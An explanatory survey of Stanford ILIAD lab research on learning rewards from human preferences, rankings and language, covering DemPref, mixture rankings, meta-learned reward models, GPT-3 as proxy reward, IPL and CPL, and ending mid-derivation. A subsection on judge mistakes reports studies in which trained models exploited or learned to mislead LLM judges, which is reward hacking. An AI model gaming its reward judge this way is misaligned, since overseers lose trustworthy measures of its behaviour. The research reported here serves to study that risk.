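# Stanford's ILIAD lab, 2021 to 2025: teaching machines from preferences, rankings and language

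## 2021: Learning what people want from demonstrations, comparisons and rankings

The Stanford Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group (ILIAD) studies how robots and other AI agents can work with people. Its stated mission is to develop theoretical foundations for human-robot and human-AI interaction, along with practical algorithms for robots. Dorsa Sadigh leads the group. Her Stanford profile lists her as an associate professor of computer science and of electrical engineering, on partial leave from June 2025 to May 2027. Much of the lab's work concerns how a machine can find out what a person wants when the person cannot write it down as a formula.

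The formula is a reward function, a rule that gives each state and action a number for how good it is. A learning agent acts through a policy, the rule (usually a neural network) by which it chooses its actions, and reinforcement learning (RL) trains that policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. But the agent optimises the reward as written, which may not match what the designer wanted. Stanford News' *Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want* (2019) describes a car in a racing game whose only instruction was to maximise speed. It floored the accelerator and spun in a tight circle, because the reward didn't include driving straight. Designers do patch rewards like this by trial and error, but Stanford AI Lab, in a blog post about the group's work, argued that patching scales badly because the designer would have to foresee every situation the robot may meet.

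An alternative is to show the robot what to do and use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. IRL works well when the demonstrations are good, but with robot arms they often aren't. An arm has more joints than a joystick has directions, and even an experienced user in the lab's tests produced a choppy motion that stopped short of the goal. People also don't always want a robot to copy them. Erdem Bıyık, Sadigh's first doctoral student, told Stanford News that people want autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they themselves drive.

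Asking people to compare behaviours avoids both problems, but each answer provides less information. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, while a demonstration records an action at every time step. Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), focuses on that trade-off and covers richer kinds of comparison and ways of picking the questions that teach the robot most.

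### Scores, beliefs and questions

In a preference query, a person views two or more segments of recorded behaviour and chooses the best one. A segment is a short sequence of states and actions. In the lab's 2021 papers, the segments are usually whole trajectories, which run from the start of a task to its end.

Learning from the answers requires some model of how people answer. The usual one for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a score for each option into the chance that a person prefers it:

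P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Here R(A) is the total reward of behaviour A. The probability that a person chooses A depends only on the difference in rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A leads by one point and 88% when A leads by two, so the model allows for mistakes and makes them most likely when the rewards are close.

The lab's main methods at this point assumed that reward is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, R = w · Φ. For a simulated car, the features Φ might be its distance from the lane centre, its speed, its heading and its distance to other cars. The robot has to learn the weights w. It keeps a Bayesian belief, which is a probability distribution over possible weights. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every candidate w by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer. A few dozen answers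 can be enough because there are only a few weights to learn.

Which question should come next? The lab's answer was the one with the highest expected information gain, which for a question Q comes to

gain(Q) = H(answer, given the current belief) − average over w of H(answer, given w)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the robot cannot predict the answer. The second is large when the person would be guessing too, and it counts against the question. Suppose a car is unsure whether its owner likes to merge at 20 or 30 miles per hour. Asking about 24.9 against 25.1 splits the range neatly in half, but the owner can't tell the two apart.

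An older method, volume removal, lacks that second term and rates questions highest when their answers look equally likely. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved that a pair of identical trajectories is therefore one of the best possible questions under volume removal. Under information gain, the same pair scores one bit minus one bit, or zero. The lab released APReL, a Python library of such query-selection methods, on 15 August 2021, according to Stanford ILIAD's *News*.

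### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

The same paper by Bıyık and colleagues, which *The International Journal of Robotics Research* accepted in August 2021, combines the two kinds of feedback in a method called DemPref.

1. The person gives one or more demonstrations. The robot treats a demonstration as more probable the more reward it earns, in proportion to exp(β w · Φ), and this sets the initial belief over w. The number β says how far to trust the demonstrator; in most of the experiments it was only 0.02.
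2. The robot searches for the question with the largest information gain minus cost, where the cost can stand for the person's time or for how hard the question is to interpret.
3. If even the best question costs more than it is worth, the process stops. Otherwise the person answers, the belief updates, and the search starts again.

Collecting demonstrations first helps because later questions can be chosen to clarify what the demonstrations left unclear, while a demonstration carries the same information whenever it arrives. The paper states as a theorem that demonstrations followed by questions yield at least as much information as the reverse order. The reasoning is solid for a single question. For a series of questions, each chosen greedily (looking one step ahead), it also requires the greedy series to do at least as well as the alternative, and the paper notes that greedy information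 gain has no such guarantee. In simulations, with 100 runs in each of four environments, starting with demonstrations did consistently better, though by small margins.

Starting with a demonstration saved many more questions. With one demonstration, the simulated learner needed 10 questions to reach an accuracy that otherwise took 30 in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 with a simulated Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm. On the Fetch task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, three demonstrations led to worse results than one because they made the learner confident in a wrong estimate of the preferences it was learning.

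In a user study, 15 participants taught a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each trained it twice, once using standard IRL with five demonstrations and once using DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. These amounts were chosen to give about equal results with a simulated user. Participants judged the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred DemPref for future use (p < 0.05 for both). The IRL robot often made no attempt to reach the goal. It had learned to weigh obstacle avoidance so heavily that, with the block closer than in training, staying away scored higher. But participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each new question.

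That study still used volume removal to choose its questions. A separate study compared volume removal with information gain, with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on the real robot. Everyone answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions easier (p < 0.005), and on the simulated tasks they also preferred the resulting behaviour. User studies therefore support each half of DemPref, but the paper has none that combines demonstrations with information gain, and the stopping rule was tested only on simulated people. Volume removal is also a low standard for ease, and in 2022 and 2023 the lab returned to the problem of informative questions that people find too hard to answer.

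### A slider instead of a choice

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) let people use a slider to show how much they prefer one trajectory to another, not just which one they prefer. In their model, the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward until it reaches the end of the scale, with random noise added. In a driving simulation with 20 questions, the alignment between learned and true weights (1 is perfect) was 0.77 with ordinary choices and 0.86 with the slider. In two studies, with 18 and 14 people teaching a robot to serve a drink, rewards learned from the slider better predicted new slider answers (p < 0.001). But participants found plain choices slightly easier to give, and they did not rate the trajectories learned from the slider significantly higher, possibly because the robot would have picked good ones anyway.

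### Rankings from people who disagree

All of these methods assume one set of weights behind the answers. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) dropped that assumption. In its running example, a robot must put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is already full, so other fruit may fall. The top shelf has some room but holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of room but holds toys. Reasonable people will disagree about where the banana should go, and a single reward fitted to their pooled answers may suit nobody. Sorting the data by person only partly solves this, because it leaves less data for each reward and the same person can want different things at different times, as a timid driver might when in a hurry.

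The method therefore assumes M different reward functions, or modes, each with its own weights and its own share α of the answers. The answers are not labeled by mode. Pairwise comparisons can fail completely here. For example, suppose two users each give half the answers. One scores options A, B and C as 2, 1 and 0, and the other scores them as 0, 1 and 2.

For a full ranking, the Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry by treating the ranking as a series of choices. The person picks a favourite from all the options, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on:

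P(A, then B, then C) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C))) × exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C)))

The first user gives the ranking A-B-C with probability 0.665 × 0.731, or about 0.49. The second user gives it with probability 0.090 × 0.269, or about 0.02. The mixture's probability is the average of the two.

| Answer | First user | Second user | Half-and-half mixture | Everyone indifferent |
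|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B over C | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A over C | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A-B-C in full | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

Pairwise questions, however many are asked, can't distinguish two people with opposite tastes from a crowd with no preferences. Rankings of three items show the difference. Together, the two people produce A-B-C and C-B-A about 26% of the time each and the other four orders about 12% each, whereas indifferent people would produce all six equally often.

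Noticing that people disagree is still short of recovering what each of them wants. For that the mixture has to be identifiable, meaning that no other set of rewards and shares would produce the same answers. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that two modes are never identifiable from rankings of only three items, so the example above could not be solved with A, B and C alone. Four items are enough for two modes. For larger mixtures they gave a sufficient condition, which Myers and colleagues extended to the case where each question ranks K trajectories out of a larger set:

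M ≤ ⌊(K − 2) / 2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. With K = 6 the right-hand side is 2! = 2, so rankings of six trajectories are enough for two modes. With K = 8 it is 3! = 6, so rankings of eight are enough for six modes. The guarantee is "generic", meaning it can fail for a vanishingly small set of parameter values, and it assumes unlimited data. Full rankings may not be necessary. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that, for two modes and at least four items, it is enough for people to rank their top three.

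The learning procedure maintains a joint probability distribution over all the weights and shares. Even with two modes, this distribution is too complicated to write down, so Myers and colleagues draw samples from it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random walk that proposes small changes to the parameters and is more likely to accept changes that explain the rankings better. They run 100 walks of 200 steps and keep only the end point of each, because one long walk tends to cover the different plausible explanations unevenly.

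The program uses the same samples to choose the next question. Six trajectories have 720 possible orders, too many to evaluate for every candidate question, so the program simulates one ranking from each sampled set of parameters. It then checks how much more probable that ranking is under the parameters that produced it than under the samples on average. A large gap means the person's answer would distinguish between the sampled sets. A randomised search then improves the question by swapping one trajectory at a time. The person ranks the chosen six, the program updates the belief, and the cycle repeats.

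### LunarLander and the banana

The experiments used LunarLander, a simple simulated spacecraft, with 1,000 trajectories described by eight features. They also used a real Fetch robot with 351 recorded ways of shelving the banana (three shelves, three speeds, three grasps and 13 positions). Every main experiment used two modes and rankings of six.

With 100 pairs of simulated users answering 15 random questions, the two-mode model's error fell as rankings came in, while a single-reward model's median error stayed roughly flat. The researchers used another 75 simulated pairs to compare ways of choosing questions. Measured by how well the learner predicted new rankings, information gain needed about 35% less data on LunarLander than random questions and about 60% less than volume removal, which did worse than random. With the Fetch trajectories, it needed about 25% less data than either. On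 LunarLander, the researchers also trained policies on the learned rewards, and those from information gain scored better on the true rewards (p < 0.05). They did not do this on the real robot, where trial-and-error training would have been unsafe.

Two online studies collected rankings from real people. Each session had 40 rankings: 15 chosen by information gain, 15 chosen at random and 10 kept for evaluation.

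- **LunarLander, 24 people.** Before each ranking the participant saw one of two instructions, to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The learner never saw the instruction. Information gain matched the final result of 15 random questions after nine or ten, a saving of about 35%.
- **Fetch, 26 people in 13 pairs.** Each ranking went at random to one member of the pair, again with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and participants followed their own tastes about the shelves. The saving was about 10%.

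Learning was significantly faster with information gain in both (p < 0.05). Those comparisons tested how to choose questions. The appendix has evidence on whether real people's answers require two rewards at all, from a comparison of the two-mode model with a crude single reward built from everyone's top choices. The two-mode model predicted the held-back rankings far better on LunarLander, where the experimenters had built in the two goals. On the shelf task, where any disagreement came from the participants, its lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The task may have been too easy, or some partners may have agreed.

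The method models rewards as linear in features that an engineer has to supply, so it cannot learn a preference that no feature captures, even with more participants. The lab had a more flexible version for comparisons, which modelled rewards as Gaussian processes, but Bıyık and colleagues expected that adding demonstrations to it would be difficult. From 2023 the lab also tried learning without a separate reward model.

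Users of the method must also choose the number of modes in advance. Myers and colleagues suggest fitting several values and comparing the results. In a synthetic test with five true modes, learning worked best with five or seven assumed modes and was significantly worse only with one, so guessing too high looks safer than treating everybody as the same. The test used rankings of six items, which are too short for the identifiability condition to cover five modes. Learning still worked, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Guaranteeing identifiability for many modes requires longer rankings, and ranking even six videos takes time.

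Finally, greedy querying usually beat random questions in these experiments, but it is not guaranteed to be close to optimal. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable even for one reward and pairwise comparisons, and in contrived cases greedy querying can do much worse than the best sequence.

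## 2022 to 2023: Using earlier tasks and language models to ask people for less

The linear reward models of 2021 could learn from a few dozen answers because an engineer had already chosen the features. A neural network finds its own features in the raw states and actions, so it can represent preferences that no engineer listed. But it has many more parameters to fit, so it needs many more answers. PEBBLE, a 2021 method that trains a neural reward model on comparisons, needed up to 50,000 of them for a single simulated robot task. A program computed the answers from the task's reward function. A person taking five seconds for each would need about 70 hours.

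To supply the missing information, the lab tried using data from tasks that robots had already learned and, separately, the general knowledge in a large language model.

### Starting from earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, built on the idea that a robot with data on opening windows and drawers shouldn't have to learn to open doors from scratch. They doubted that better-chosen questions alone would reduce the need for human feedback enough, and cited studies outside robotics in which active querying did little better than random sampling.

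Their method pre-trains the reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks. Ordinary pre-training would look for one set of weights that fits all of those tasks at once, which is awkward if one task is to open a door and another is to close it. Hejna and Sadigh instead used Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which looks for weights that become good at any one task after a little training on it. It minimises

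Σ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ), summed over the earlier tasks i

ψ stands for the network's weights, Dᵢ for the comparisons from task i, and L for the error in predicting which segment is preferred under the Bradley-Terry model. The expression ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ) gives the weights after one training step of size α on task i. MAML evaluates the weights after that step, so the starting weights can predict poorly on every task as long as they adapt quickly.

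The new task then proceeds in a loop.

1. The robot acts with its current policy and stores what happens.
2. At regular intervals, the program picks pairs of segments on which an ensemble of three reward models disagrees most about the likely answer. A person chooses the better segment in each pair.
3. The program resets the reward model to its pre-trained weights and adapts it again, using every answer so far.
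4. The program relabels the stored experience with the new rewards, and the policy continues training on it.

The reset helps because MAML prepared those weights for fast adaptation. A version that started from them once and then trained normally did worse.

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks for a robot arm. They pre-trained on ten tasks and evaluated on six others, using between 200 comparisons (for closing a window) and 2,500 (for sweeping an object into a hole). For each task, this was a twentieth of the most feedback they gave PEBBLE. On every new task except pressing a button, the policy ended up as good as one trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the smaller amounts of feedback, but roughly matched the method when given 20 times more.

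A program again gave all the answers and never made a mistake, so these results describe an ideal user. The method also had far more data than PEBBLE. Each of the ten earlier tasks came in 25 variations with 6,000 comparisons apiece, for a total of 1.5 million. These comparisons took no human effort because the benchmark supplies the rewards, which a robot in a home would not have. For cases where only the old policies remain, Hejna and Sadigh suggest treating the behaviour of a task's own policy as better, for that task, than the behaviour of the other policies.

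Needing fewer queries made it possible for real people to answer them. One expert user trained policies on four simulated tasks with 36 to 100 queries each. Closing a window took 64 queries and about 45 minutes, while the user trained four policies side by side. PEBBLE failed completely on that task. It made some progress on closing a door, probably because slamming the arm into the door works, whereas the pre-trained reward encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first. Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, joined the expert on a simple reaching task with 48 answers per policy, and all four got better results with the pre-trained model. Performance began to fall when a user's answers matched the task's reward less than 75% of the time. The group was small and unusually skilled, so it is still unclear how the method would work for a novice.

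In the last test, Hejna and Sadigh used a real Franka Panda, a research robot arm. They trained the policies in simulation with artificial answers, transferred them to the arm and measured how far the hand or block ended up from the goal.

| Task | Pre-trained reward model | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reach, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Push a block, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
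| Push a block, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

Pre-training helped every time. But the paper defines success as ending within 2.5 cm when reaching and 5 cm when pushing, and all four averages are above those limits.

### Questions that look identical

In the trials with people, viewers often saw no difference between the two segments in the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most. Artificial answers had hidden this problem. In 2021 the lab had used information gain to avoid questions that leave a person guessing, and ensemble disagreement likewise avoids pairs in which every network rates the two segments about equally. But both measures estimate difficulty from the reward model's own predictions, and a neural network can give clearly different rewards to two segments whose joint positions differ too little for anyone to notice.

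Hejna and Sadigh responded by letting users skip a question and by drawing half of the Meta-World questions at random. The random questions probably did little harm, since in a separate comparison disagreement sampling helped a lot with opening a drawer but made no difference on some other tasks. Pre-training also helped, because it steered the arm towards objects early on. The user might then compare a closed window with an open one, while PEBBLE's questions still showed two nearly identical arm positions. On the Meta-World tasks, the user skipped fewer questions and answered more accurately with the pre-trained model.

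Skipping still wastes a question, and later researchers have tried to learn from the skips. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which works with recorded data, arranges segments in an abstract space so that pairs people could tell apart lie far from each other and pairs they skipped lie close together. It then favours questions about distant pairs. With simulated users who skipped hard questions, it had the highest average success rate on all seven Meta-World tasks at the lower of two skip settings. For walking robots, *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) changes the behaviour people are asked to compare. It trains a new policy from scratch after each round of answers and rewards it partly for being easy to tell apart from its predecessors. That part carries 60% of the weight.

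### A language model as the reward

Even 64 comparisons are a lot to ask of someone who could explain the goal in a sentence. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) let the user explain the goal in a prompt, written once before training. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 then evaluates the agent's behaviour, and its evaluation serves as a proxy reward, a stand-in for the reward the user has in mind. Later robotics work would instead use language models to write reward functions as code.

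One of the paper's examples comes from DealOrNoDeal, a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, divide some books, hats and balls that each of them values differently. The user wants Alice, the learning agent, to be a versatile negotiator. The prompt has four parts:

1. A description of the task.
2. The user's example. In a past negotiation Alice asked for a book and a hat, then for a book and a ball. The user has marked this as versatile because Alice suggested different proposals.
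3. The latest episode, which a small program has turned into text. Alice asked for a book and a hat, Bob made a counter-offer, Alice asked for a book and a hat again, and they agreed on five points each.
4. A question: is Alice a versatile negotiator?

GPT-3 outputs "No". A second program converts that into a reward of 0, where a "Yes" would have earned 1, and the RL algorithm updates Alice's policy before the next negotiation. Alice had repeated a proposal, though the deal was a good one under the game's own scoring, worth one point more to her than the deal in the user's example. Over many episodes, negotiations with varied proposals become more common because they earn the reward.

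Kwon and colleagues tested the idea in three domains and defined a true reward for each objective to check the results against. Where the prompt contained examples, the baseline was a small supervised model trained on the same examples. In the matrix games, which used no examples, the baseline was GPT-3 with a prompt that didn't mention the objective. The table gives average accuracy, first for the reward labels and then for the agents trained on them.

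| Domain | Labels: baseline | Labels: GPT-3 | Agent: baseline | Agent: GPT-3 | Agent: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DealOrNoDeal | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The agent had to learn which offers its user would reject, such as those below 30% of the total. With ten labeled examples, GPT-3 and the supervised model did about equally well. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, while the supervised model, which couldn't use the explanation, got worse. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labeling accuracy fell by 31.67%. This almost certainly means about 32 percentage points, because the paper's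 reported differences match percentage points wherever the table allows a check.

The explanation may have given GPT-3 the rule, so that it didn't have to infer it from the example. The sample prompt in the paper's appendix explains that the player should reject $0.22 because it is less than $3, which is exactly 30% of the $10 at stake. The result is still useful, because stating a rule is easier than labeling ten cases, but it is weak evidence that GPT-3 can work out a preference from one example.

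The matrix games were four standard two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt named a well-known objective, such as the greatest total welfare or Pareto-optimality (no player can gain without another losing), and gave no examples. Naming the objective raised label accuracy by 48 points. When the researchers shuffled which payoffs went with which actions, the gain fell to 36 points. They suspect that GPT-3's training data included the games in their usual form, so part of the higher score may reflect memory. With the payoffs in their usual order, agents reached 100% on total welfare and equality and 75% on Pareto-optimality and Rawlsian fairness, which favours the worst-off player. The agents could be more accurate than their labels because an agent needs only one correct outcome, and a game may have several.

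DealOrNoDeal was the hardest test, with negotiations of up to 100 steps and four negotiating styles (versatile, push-over, competitive and stubborn). Given three explained examples per style, GPT-3 trained agents that were 46 points more accurate than those trained by the supervised model and 4 points less accurate than those trained on the true reward. The supervised model would have needed hundreds more examples to label as accurately as GPT-3, except on the versatile style. There it already matched GPT-3, but only because it answered "no" 96% of the time and "no" was usually correct. The agent it trained for that style almost never received a reward and so learned badly, which shows that a model's labeling accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it trains an agent.

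In a pilot study, ten people each chose a negotiating style, either from the list or one of their own, such as "polite". Each picked three sample negotiations, marked whether they showed the style and explained why. The researchers trained one agent on those answers and another on the same answers with yes and no reversed. Users rated the first 3.72 out of 5 for matching their style and the second 1.56 (p < 0.001). This suggests that three explained examples from an ordinary user can steer an agent toward the style they want. But an agent trained to do the opposite is easy to beat, and the study didn't include an agent trained with the supervised model or one with no particular style.

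### When the judge makes mistakes

Kwon and colleagues' games gave their agents little room to exploit GPT-3's errors. In the Ultimatum Game and the matrix games, the agent makes one choice from a short list, and the researchers had collected GPT-3's judgments in advance. Even in the negotiations, the agent could only combine five kinds of move. A policy with more freedom may find behaviour that the language model wrongly rewards, which RL then reinforces. This is called reward hacking.

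Language models now often judge other language models' answers during training, and their verdicts have become more detailed than yes or no. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for example, has a judge score each answer against a checklist for that question. More detailed scores don't remove the risk that models learn to exploit the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against various judges and had a stronger judge evaluate the results. Judges that scored without reasoning first led to reward hacking at every size. Models trained against judges that reasoned first were also rated highly by the stronger judge, but the researchers found that these models had learned to mislead both judges. The two kinds of judge had differed much less on a fixed set of test answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao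 and Qin (2026) likewise found that a judge's measured accuracy did not predict exploitation, which occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs and only on hard problems.

Mistakes can do damage even when nothing exploits them. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One judge, set to be strict, rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. On questions outside its training data, the trained model then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. This loss did not show in its overall accuracy or refusal rate. A majority vote of five judges caused much the same loss because the judges doubted the same kind of answer, but a far stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused none. Isolated errors mostly affected only the questions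 on which they occurred. An average like GPT-3's 90% in DealOrNoDeal therefore doesn't show whether the other 10% is scattered or falls on one kind of behaviour.

Using a text-only model with robots also required someone to write a program that described each episode in words. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can judge a video directly. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 of these models on videos of real robots and found that none was reliable across all tasks and robots. In simulation, they found that a learned yes/no reward trained policies much more slowly than a learned progress score, although the true yes/no reward worked well. This suggests that yes/no rewards are mainly a problem when they contain errors, perhaps because a single error flips the whole reward.

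They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks with three sources of reward and measured success over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues trained on about 45,000 scored examples, some with scores from people, did much better than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a larger Google robotics model that received only a prompt, as GPT-3 had. The better model still relied on labeling, but its developers had done it in advance, much as the 1.5 million comparisons in the few-shot method came before the user's 64. In these simulations, more accurate reward models also produced better policies (a correlation of 0.83), which makes models that judge robots look more predictable than models that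 judge free text. One possible reason is that a robot arm can't use persuasive text to raise its score.

The wording of the goal also matters. Kwon and colleagues had found GPT-3 fairly robust to prompt changes for the stubborn style. Its labels were 97% accurate with the original prompt, 91% with synonyms for "stubborn" and, on average, 79% when the researchers changed or removed the explanations. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, ran a harsher test, with about nine rewordings of the goal for each robot video. GPT-5.1 rated the same behaviour a failure under one wording and a success under another for 15% to 30% of the videos, depending on the type of rewording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 5% to 16%, and RoboReward 8B for 3% to 11%. The two findings are compatible because a video counts as contradictory if any two wordings lead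 to different verdicts. Any single rewording reversed GPT-5.1's original verdict only 4% to 10% of the time. But a user of Kwon and colleagues' method writes the prompt once, so an unlucky phrase would distort the reward throughout training.

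## 2023 to 2024: Learning from preferences without a separate reward model

In 2023 the lab released two methods that learn from people's preferences without fitting a separate reward model.

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to people's comparisons, then use RL to train a policy on that model's rewards. Many RL algorithms put another network, the critic, between the reward model and the policy. The critic learns the Q-function, which gives the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given state, and the policy favours actions with high Q-values.

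Errors in the predicted rewards can grow because the Q-function adds up many of these rewards. If the reward model overrates standing still by 0.1 per step, and each step counts 1% less than the one before, the Q-value of standing still forever is 10 points too high. The policy may then learn to stand still.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Casper and colleagues, including Sadigh, sorted the difficulties of RLHF into problems with the feedback, the reward model and the policy. It classed some of these as fundamental, including two that dropping the separate reward model doesn't solve. People can't reliably judge behaviour on tasks that are too hard for them, and one reward function can't represent a group that disagrees.

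### Reading the reward off the Q-function

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, started from the observation that a Q-function already contains the reward. For a fixed policy, the two are related by the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]

V(s′) is the future reward expected from the next state, E is an average over the possible next states, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Rearranging gives

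r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × E[V(s′)]

If γ is 0.9 and an action with a Q-value of 10 leads to a state worth 9, the action's reward must be 1.9. Each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so an algorithm doesn't need to learn both.

Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) works with offline data, meaning behaviour recorded beforehand. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program takes some compared segments and uses the equation to work out the reward that the current Q-function implies for each step.
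2. It puts the summed rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the Q-function to make people's actual answers more probable.
3. It updates the estimate of V towards the value of a better policy. This step can also use recordings that nobody has compared.
4. It trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high Q-values for their state.

The answers alone don't determine the level of the Q-function. If every reward rises by one point, the predicted preferences between equally long segments stay the same, but with γ = 0.99 every Q-value rises by 100. An algorithm that keeps improving its policy may therefore push the estimates up without end. Hejna and Sadigh add a regularisation term that penalises the squared implied rewards. This keeps the rewards near zero and singles out one solution. Without the term, the score on one dataset for Hopper, a simulated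 one-legged robot, fell from 73.6 to 10.4, and the score on a task of moving a can fell from 57.6 to 13.8.

The main test used eight datasets with 100 or 500 real human comparisons each. Four came from simulated walking and hopping robots, and four from a simulated arm lifting a cube or moving a can. Hejna and Sadigh compared IPL with Preference Transformer, whose reward model is a large transformer network, and with an ordinary reward model that they had re-tuned. The table gives normalised scores, where higher is better.

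| Dataset | Preference Transformer | Re-tuned reward model | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 84.5 | 70.2 | 73.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 69.0 | 103.0 | 74.5 |
| Walker, replay | 71.3 | 68.8 | 59.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 110.1 | 109.1 | 108.5 |
| Lift, skilled demonstrators | 91.8 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| Lift, mixed demonstrators | 86.8 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| Can, skilled demonstrators | 69.7 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
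| Can, mixed demonstrators | 50.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Average standard deviation | 9.1 | 8.2 | 4.8 |

IPL beat Preference Transformer on five of the eight with less than a tenth of the parameters (about 279,000 against 2.9 million). But the re-tuned reward model had a higher mean score than IPL on six. The paper describes IPL as equal or better on six because it counts scores within 5% of the best as ties. IPL also used only about 20% fewer parameters than the re-tuned model.

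IPL's results varied less between training runs, as one would expect if removing the reward model removes a source of error. However, nearly all of the difference from the re-tuned model comes from the Hopper replay dataset, where that model's standard deviation was 35. Over the other seven datasets, the two methods' average standard deviations are almost identical (4.4 and 4.5). In a separate test on five Meta-World tasks, with a program giving the answers, IPL varied less at three of the four dataset sizes, which offers some further support. IPL can still be unstable, because its implied reward and policy both keep changing during training.

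### Judging decisions instead of totals

IPL keeps the usual assumption that people compare segments by their summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people look at the quality of the decisions instead. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. It moves towards the goal in one two-step segment and away from it in another. Both segments end before the goal, so both total −2, and the summed-reward model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. Most people would surely choose the segment in which the robot gets closer.

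Regret captures the difference by measuring how much a behaviour loses against the best policy. For a segment, it is the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps, where the star means that the best policy takes over afterwards. The segment that moves towards the goal has zero regret. Each step away adds two points of regret, one for the step and one for coming back, so the other segment has a regret of four. With negative regret as the score, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the robot moving towards the goal.

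To test the idea on people, Knox and colleagues taught 50 participants the rewards in a grid-world delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences. Prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which roughly corresponds to giving the chosen option a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret described the preferences better than summed reward did, but left much about them unexplained.

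### Turning preferences directly into a policy

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, used the regret model to learn from preferences without RL or a reward model. Knox was a co-author, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, helped fund the work. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024.

The derivation begins with the advantage, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is the negative of one step's regret. It then borrows a result from maximum-entropy RL, in which the agent earns a bonus, scaled by a number α, for keeping its actions varied. In that setting the best policy chooses each action with probability exp(A\*(s, a) / α), so

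A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

An action's advantage can therefore be read from how likely the best policy is to take it. Replacing A\* in the regret model and writing π for the policy being trained gives the loss of Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL):

loss = −log [ exp(S⁺) / (exp(S⁺) + exp(S⁻)) ], where S = Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ)

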